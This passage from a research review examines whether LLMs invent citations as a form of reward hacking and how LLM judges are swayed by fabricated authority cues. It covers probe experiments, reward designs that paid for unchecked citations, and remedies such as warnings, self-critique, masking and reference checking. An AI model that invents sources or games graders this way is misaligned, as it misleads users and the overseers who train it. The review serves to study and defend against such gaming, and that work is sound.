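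Naboulsi first trained the probe to distinguish true from false general statements, and it ranked a true statement above a false one 95% of the time. On the model's own citations it scored 43%, no better than chance. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that a probe for deliberate deception failed to detect unintended deception. Naboulsi then trained a probe on citations and tested it on citations from other questions, where it ranked a real citation above an invented one 89% of the time. Question difficulty did not explain this result, since a probe trained to predict difficulty scored only 52%.

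Naboulsi claims only that inventing a reference leaves a detectable trace, not that the model represents the reference as fake. The trace may be mostly in the wording. The text-only classifier described in the previous section scored almost as high (88%) on models it had been trained on. Naboulsi's probe averages the activations over the words of the citation, so it could be detecting the same clues. Running a text-only classifier on the same citations would show how much the activations add.

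### Would an unchecking grader prefer the inventions?

Reward hacking also requires graders to favor such answers. Naboulsi's fourth experiment replaced the grader with a small statistical model that used only four features of an answer: the number of citations, how closely they followed a standard format, how plausible the authors' names looked, and how plausible the publications looked. The statistical model was trained on 14,400 answers from the two Llama series, then used to compare 3,600 pairs of answers from OLMo's base and finished models. It picked the finished model's answer 86% of the time.

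Half of the 14,400 training answers came from post-trained models, which suggests that the labels only marked each answer as base or post-trained. If so, the preference is partly built into the labels, and no person or LLM judge had to prefer anything. The statistical model learned how citations in post-trained answers differ from those in base answers, then recognized the same differences in another series of models. The 86% would then show that post-training changed citations in similar ways in both series, but not that real graders reward the change.

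When Naboulsi looked only at pairs with equal numbers of citations, the preference fell to 51.6%. Naboulsi concludes that the statistical model favored answers with more citations and that scholarly-looking detail added almost nothing. The conclusion about quantity is convincing, but these pairs can hardly test the effect of detail. Of the 904 pairs, 856 were ties, each counted as half a win. Only about 190 of OLMo's base answers contained a citation, so in at least 700 of the pairs neither answer had one, and there was no detail to compare. In the 48 pairs that were not tied, the statistical model chose the finished model's answer 38 times, so detail may matter when it is present.

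Whether real graders reward quantity depends on who they are, as the different preferences of Search Arena's and SciArena's voters showed.

### Changing the reward

Naboulsi answers "possibly, but not proven" to the question of whether fake citations are reward hacking. The study compares models before and after training that changed many things, including their examples, their style and their willingness to follow instructions. An experiment would have to change only the reward to isolate its effect.

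Such an experiment could take several copies of one model after supervised fine-tuning and give them the same questions and the same amount of further training, but different rewards. One group of copies would be rewarded only for the quality of the answer. A second group would also earn a bonus for each reference, whether or not it exists, and a third would earn the bonus only for references that a database confirms. If the second group then invented more references than the other two on new questions, the unchecked bonus would be the cause. Obedience could not explain the difference, because all the copies would have received the same requests. The experimenter would need to measure both the number of invented references and their share of all references, since a model can invent more simply by citing more. Having several copies in each group would show how much the results vary by chance.

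*DR Tulu* (2025), which trained a model to write research reports, made this kind of comparison. It continued two runs from the same checkpoint with identical settings, except that only one kept a reward for citations. It compared the models' benchmark scores, which averaged 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. These similar averages don't show whether one model invented more sources.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, did reward unchecked citations. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. For each question the model wrote eight answers, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The reward was

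1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length,

with each feature measured relative to the untrained model's answers. Whether the answer was right made no difference to the reward.

The average number of citations per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609. Answers also became 81% longer, but length alone does not explain the increase, since citations per 100 words rose about sixfold. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the longer answers often hit the limit of 256 tokens (word fragments) before giving the final "yes" or "no".

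So the model learned to cite more when it was rewarded for citing. Sahoo and Shenk did not look up the new citations in a case database, so it is unknown how many were invented. In a sample of 84 answers, their software found 12 case names after training, five of which were "Boxx v. Long". The software kept only one word of each party's name, so "Shoe v. Washington" is probably the real case *International Shoe v. Washington*. Sahoo and Shenk also trained only one copy of the model and did not run a comparison without the citation bonus, so the rewards for jargon and length may have contributed to the rise in citations.

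Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student project at Stanford, tested the opposite reward. Software looked up each reference given by Llama 3.1 8B in answer to medical questions. For an answer with a share v of real references, the reward was approximately

v − 2(1 − v) = 3v − 2,

less a small penalty for sentences without a citation. An answer with no references scored −1.

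The share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% at the best point in training, then rose to about 80%. Most of the improvement came from adding real references, which rose from 168 to 287 across 160 answers, while invented ones fell only from about 990 to 945. The reward depended on whether a cited work existed, not on whether it was relevant, and on one specialized question the model shifted toward citing famous papers on other topics. Training with a reward like this can therefore replace fabricated citations with real ones that don't support the claim. Goyal trained the 8B model this way only once, though a smaller model improved and then slipped back in much the same way.

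The formula also implies, though Goyal does not discuss it, that citing references scores higher than citing none only if 3v − 2 is greater than −1, that is, if more than a third of the references are real. The model never came close to that on the test questions. Its best average score was −1.31, so it would have scored higher by citing nothing. Yet the number of references per answer rose slightly, from 7.2 to 7.7. The likely reason is that the model almost never left out references before training, and this kind of training can reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally.

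A weakness in a reward therefore doesn't prove that a model will learn to exploit it. *HERALD* (2026), an audit of rewards that require proof of retrieval, recommends asking separately whether the scorer is robust, whether the model encounters the scorer's flaws during training, and how this affects the model's behavior. Experiments that add fake references to finished answers test only the scorer. Models would probably encounter a scorer's weakness for invented references during training, since many already invent them when a user asks for sources.

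## What reduces the effect?

A developer can warn a judge about authority cues, have it review its own verdict, hide the cues, or check them. A warning adds a few dozen words to each prompt, while checking takes at least one search per reference.

Most experiments with these remedies are weak tests because they put the cue only on wrong answers. With two options, a judge that learns to reject whichever answer has the cue will always be right, but in ordinary use it would reject good answers that have references. The judges in Lukassen et al. (2026) would have passed such a test without any remedy, because a fabricated reference on the worse answer raised their accuracy.

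### Warnings, worked examples and reflection

Wang and colleagues tried three additions to the judge's instructions. The first was a general warning about four biases. On authority bias, it advised the judge to check the facts itself because titles and citations can mislead. The second was a set of five worked examples for each bias. In one, a Harvard chemistry professor claims that the symbol Na stands for nitrogen, and the example explains why the judge should trust the periodic table instead. The third asked the judge to reflect on whether its reasoning was biased and to correct it if so, but the instruction didn't name any specific bias.

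The reported gains in accuracy are up to 19 percentage points from the warning, 27 from worked examples and 16 from reflection. Each figure is the largest average gain found across several biases and two sets of questions. Only the 16-point gain comes from the authority tests. The other two come from tests in which a claimed majority favored the wrong answer. The table gives the average accuracy of the five judges in the authority tests.

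| Questions | No cue | Cue, no remedy | Warning | Worked examples | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthy-DPO (preferences) | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Chemistry (facts) | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

On Truthy-DPO, the cue lowered the judges' accuracy by only one point, but the worked examples raised it by 14 points, to a level above all four of the study's averages without a cue (0.63 to 0.71). Removing a bias should only return accuracy to its level without the cue, so the examples must have done something else. They may have taught the judges to avoid the answer with the cue, since the authority in the printed example is wrong.

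The chemistry results are more encouraging, because reflection brought the average score back to its level without the cue. But the results varied widely between judges. DeepSeek-V3 reached only 0.34, well below the 0.51 it scored without a cue, while R1-70b reached 0.60, far above its earlier 0.40. Wang and colleagues did not test the remedies on questions without a cue, so some of the gain may have come from more careful reasoning about chemistry, which would help whether or not the prompt mentioned a professor.

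They also conclude that reflection suits reasoning models best. The authority results on chemistry don't support this, since the two reasoning judges and the three ordinary ones both gained about 16 points on average.

Hwang and colleagues were less successful with similar prompts. They told Qwen2.5-14B, which was again scoring faulty math solutions, to ignore persuasion and grade only the solution's quality. This weakened some appeals, such as those to pity and to the judge's own past verdicts. It did not weaken appeals that flattered the judge as a logical model or asked it to return a favor. Asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to increase the bias, because the judge often used the persuasive statement in its justification.

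The discussion doesn't address the claim of expertise separately. On these problems, the claim had raised this judge's average score only from 3.57 to 3.63 out of 5, so tests with this judge could hardly have shown whether a prompt removed the effect.

### Having the judge review its verdict

Another approach is to check for bias in a separate step. In 2024, Ye and colleagues gave models the prompt a judge would receive and descriptions of eight biases, then asked which biases the prompt contained. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3.5 each recognized authority bias in 84% of cases.

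That figure is weak evidence of how useful the detector would be, because Ye and colleagues did not report how often it flags a prompt with no bias. The instructions said that researchers were testing for biases, which encourages the model to find one. Claude never answered "none" for any of the eight biases, so it might flag every prompt. The description of authority bias was also broad enough to cover any prompt encouraging citations that might be false, including an ordinary request for sources. These two models also had the smallest excesses in CALM's authority test, so a detector was least necessary for them.

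*The Judge Can Debias Itself* goes further by having the judge act on what it finds. The method has three steps:

1. The judge chooses between two answers without explaining its choice.
2. The same model receives the question, the answers, the verdict and a description of authority bias. It reasons about whether the bias influenced the verdict and concludes "yes" or "no". Its instructions are to say "no" in ambiguous cases.
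3. The model sees the question, the answers, the first verdict and the analysis, and makes a final choice.

The study compares this self-critique with two alternatives. The first adds a warning to the original prompt that fake citations and jargon do not make an answer correct and that an answer without sources may still be right. The second replaces the self-critique with a critique from a small model that other researchers had trained to detect four biases. The questions are the TruthfulQA ones described earlier, on which every wrong answer has invented scholarly support.

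| Judge | No remedy | Warning | Self-critique | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |

The warning worked best for all three judges and took the least compute. It corrected 62 of Claude's 106 original errors, while self-critique corrected 28. The published accuracy implies that the warning also introduced three new errors, whereas self-critique introduced none.

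Self-critique often failed even though the model had identified the problem. In the Wakefield example, the model wrote in its critique that the paper was fraudulent, but concluded that the judge had probably chosen the answer for its relevance to the question. In the second step, the model has to explain why the judge made its choice, which nobody can determine from a single letter. Asking the model whether the chosen answer is true might work better, though the study did not test this.

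A warning has to name authority bias to help much. The original prompt already included an instruction to avoid "any potential bias", and Claude still made 106 errors. A critique about bias in general raised Claude's accuracy by only 2 points, compared with nearly 6 for one that named authority bias. A critique that described all seven of the study's biases, without indicating which one to expect, worked as well as the specific one. Developers therefore don't need to know in advance which bias will appear, but they do need to include authority bias in the list.

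The reflection prompt that helped with chemistry was just as general, but the judge reflected before giving a verdict. Self-critique starts from an existing verdict, which may bias the model toward keeping it. The study ruled out that this happens only because the model is told the verdict is its own, since Claude did about equally well when told that the verdict came from another model.

All of these gains come from a test in which the correct answer never has a citation and may also sound casual or unsure. The warning tells the judge not to penalize such answers, which comes close to describing the correct option. It also says to ignore "the presence or absence of references", so a judge that followed it exactly would not penalize references either. The study did not put citations on correct answers, so it is unknown whether judges treat references neutrally after the warning.

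### Evidence before the verdict

*Faithful or Fabricated?* tests a stricter procedure called Proof-Before-Preference, in which the judge must record its evidence before stating a preference. The judge compares two summaries of a document in three stages. It first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, and supports every note with a passage from the document or the summaries. The notes are then locked, and the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes. Finally, the total scores decide the verdict, and the judge justifies it in one sentence that refers to the notes.

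In the test closest to an authority cue, each summary had a badge that looked credible but carried no information. The same model had written both summaries, so they were usually about equally good. Five small judges (7 to 9 billion parameters) each compared 1,000 pairs. The last column shows the increase, in percentage points, in how often judges chose the summary that gained from the badges.

| Procedure | Ties without badges | Ties with badges | Shift toward one summary |
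|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 0% | 0% | 21 to 45 |
| Judge considers the four criteria first | 71–84% | 10–24% | 44 to 67 |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 82–94% | 82–93% | less than 1 |

Asking the judges to consider the criteria, without locking their notes, made them more sensitive to the badges. A list of criteria may give a judge more ways to justify a preference that came from the badge. This resembles what Hwang and colleagues found with step-by-step reasoning.

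Locking the notes nearly eliminated the effect, but it also produced ties on most pairs. Many of those ties were correct, since two people who compared 100 of the pairs declared ties on 94 and 92 of them. However, a judge that always declared a tie would also look perfectly robust, so Proof-Before-Preference must be tested on pairs where one summary is clearly better. The study includes such a test, comparing summaries by an LLM with ones made by older software, but doesn't state which procedure the judges used.

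The method may also protect against labels better than against references. A judge that must quote the answer can't quote a label, which is outside the text, but it could quote a fabricated reference as evidence of accuracy. Locking the notes would then preserve the mistake. Requiring support from an independent document would prevent this, but many questions don't come with one.

Proof-Before-Preference needs several model calls in sequence and much more text than an immediate verdict. The study did not measure this overhead and gives no confidence intervals.

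### Hiding the cue

Removing author names, credentials and source labels from the prompt keeps them from swaying the judge. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, the judges that gave immediate verdicts chose the first summary 46 to 55% of the time without labels and 23 to 100% of the time with the badges. Removal takes almost no effort and is normally the first thing to try, except when the author matters to the task, such as predicting how readers will receive a famous writer's new story.

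Authority claims inside an answer are harder to remove. Software can delete the comments from a program, but this may also remove explanations of what the code does. Removing a sentence such as "a math expert reviewed this solution" requires a filter that can tell it apart from the solution.

Evaluators can delete references or replace them with a neutral marker such as "[source]". A marker hides the names, titles and dates but, unlike deletion, still shows where the answer cites something, so a judge could reward an answer for having many markers.

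Deleting a bracketed reference from the end of an answer completely undoes CALM's cue, because it leaves the original answer. The 2026 judges would return to their ordinary accuracy, whichever answer had the reference. They would lose the accuracy they gained when the reference was on the worse answer, but that gain depended on the reference marking the answer to reject.

When a reference is part of a sentence, a filter has to rewrite the sentence to remove it. For example, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* includes an answer that credits a claim about phone batteries to Sokolov and colleagues. After filtering, the answer would become "phones die if charged past 100%", which is easier to judge on its merits. But an LLM that rewrites thousands of answers will sometimes change their meaning, and the scholarly jargon around a citation may remain.

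Masking also hides real differences in quality. If two answers make the same medical claim, one citing a relevant clinical trial and the other an invented paper, they look identical once the references are hidden. A judge also can't distinguish surprising claims that have support from those that don't, so it may favor the answer that sounds more familiar. If the verdicts serve as rewards in training, a model isn't rewarded for inventing references or for finding real ones.

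A better arrangement is for the judge to score the content with the references hidden and for a separate checker to score the references. The developer then decides how much the reference score should count, which might be a lot for a legal brief and nothing for a short story.

### Checking every reference

The checker applies the three checks described earlier (existence, details and support) to each reference and gives no credit to one that fails any of them. This is the only remedy here that can distinguish a useful citation from one that only looks authoritative, but its mistakes affect honest writers as well as dishonest ones.

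Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 citations: 100 are fabricated, 200 are real but don't support the claim, and 700 are real and do support it. Assume the lookup, including the comparison of details, rejects 80% of fabricated references and 10% of real ones. Among those that pass, the support check rejects 85% of the fabricated or unsupportive references and 20% of the supportive ones. These rates are hypothetical, though some of the checkers described earlier had similar ones.

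| | Fabricated | Real, unsupported | Real, supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 200 | 700 |
| Rejected by the lookup | 80 | 20 | 70 |
| Rejected by the support check | 17 | 153 | 126 |
| Given credit | 3 | 27 | 504 |

The checks reduce the share of bad citations from 30% of the total to under 6% of those given credit, but they also reject 196 of the 700 sound citations, or 28%. The lookup alone wrongly flags 90 real references as fabricated, more than the 80 fabricated ones it catches. If only 10 of the 1,000 references were fabricated, it would catch 8 and wrongly flag 99.

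How the score uses these results matters as much as the error rates. A strict developer might fail any answer that contains a rejected citation. If each sound citation has a 28% chance of rejection, independently of the others, an answer with five sound citations would fail with probability

1 − 0.72⁵ ≈ 0.81.

Four out of five perfectly sourced answers would fail, and a model trained on such scores would learn to cite as little as possible. Giving credit for each citation separately avoids this.

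Giving no credit for failed citations also leaves a small incentive to invent them. In the example, a fabricated reference still earns the bonus 3% of the time, an unsupported one 13.5% and a supported one 72%. If a failure costs nothing, adding a bad reference can only help. Suppose instead that each failure costs a fifth of the bonus. The average payoff, as a fraction of the bonus, is then

- fabricated: 0.03 − 0.97 × 0.2 ≈ −0.16
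- real but unsupported: 0.135 − 0.865 × 0.2 ≈ −0.04
- real and supported: 0.72 − 0.28 × 0.2 ≈ 0.66.

Even a small penalty removes the incentive to include bad citations while leaving a good reward for sound ones. A penalty above about 2.6 times the bonus would discourage sound citations too.

A person could also review the 170 references that fail the lookup, so that the 90 real ones aren't treated as fabricated. References that the checker can't open should count as undecided, because a paywall isn't evidence of fabrication. Otherwise, models might learn to avoid good journals that block automated readers.

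The result of the check should be factored into the score arithmetically, not given to the judge as a note, because the note would itself be an authority cue. Shah and colleagues' judges, for example, relied on an official-looking record even where it was wrong.

Checking references is the most expensive of these remedies, since an answer with ten references may need dozens of searches and page readings. The developer can save money by using a cheaper model, because the most expensive judge in Leung and colleagues' study was no more reliable than much cheaper ones. Checking a random sample of references costs even less and is enough to estimate how often a model invents sources, but it leaves most individual answers unchecked.

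### Auditing a judge

Judges differ so much that a developer can't safely choose a remedy from published averages. A judge that rewards references needs different treatment from one that penalizes them. The following audit can tell them apart:

1. Collect a few hundred pairs of answers from the judge's normal work, and have people mark the better answer in each. With 150 pairs, the margin of error is roughly 5 to 7 points, and halving it takes four times as many.
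2. Run the judge twice on the unaltered pairs. Randomize which answer comes first, then keep that order for every later run. The share of verdicts that change is the noise baseline.
3. Add a fabricated reference to the worse answer in every pair and run the judge again. Then remove it, add one to the better answer, and repeat.
4. Do the same with a real reference that a person has read and found to support the answer, and with a neutral sentence of the same length.
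5. For each run, subtract the noise baseline from the share of changed verdicts. Count separately the verdicts that moved toward the altered answer and away from it.

The prompts that Ye and colleagues used to generate references are a convenient starting point, but the printed versions are instructions to match the source to the question. An auditor should instead match it to a claim in the answer. Otherwise, the judge may be reacting to a poor fit between the reference and the answer. Real references can be added only to answers that contain at least one true claim worth citing, because a false claim has no genuine support.

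Suppose a judge changes 24 of 300 verdicts in a plain rerun, and 60 when one answer includes a fabricated reference. Of those 60, 48 move away from the answer with the reference and 12 move toward it. The reference therefore raises the rate of changed verdicts by 12 percentage points, and the net shift is 12 points against the answer that includes it.

| Verified real reference | Neutral sentence | Likely explanation | What to try |
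|---|---|---|---|
| Little effect, or helps | Little effect | The judge notices bad references | Keep references visible, and check them if sourcing matters |
| Hurts about as much | Little effect | The judge dislikes references in general | A specific warning, or masking |
| Hurts about as much | Hurts about as much | The judge dislikes added text | Instructions about length, or masking |

If the fabricated reference had helped the answer as much as the real one, the judge would be rewarding the appearance of a source. Masking references and checking them separately would then be the safest choice, particularly if the verdicts are used as rewards in training.

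The audit should be repeated with the remedy in place. A successful remedy reduces the excess for fabricated references on both the better and the worse answers, without making the judge less accurate on the unaltered pairs. If accuracy improves only when the reference is on the worse answer, the judge has probably just learned to avoid references. A new version of the judge needs a new audit, since GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o responded in opposite directions to the same kind of cue.
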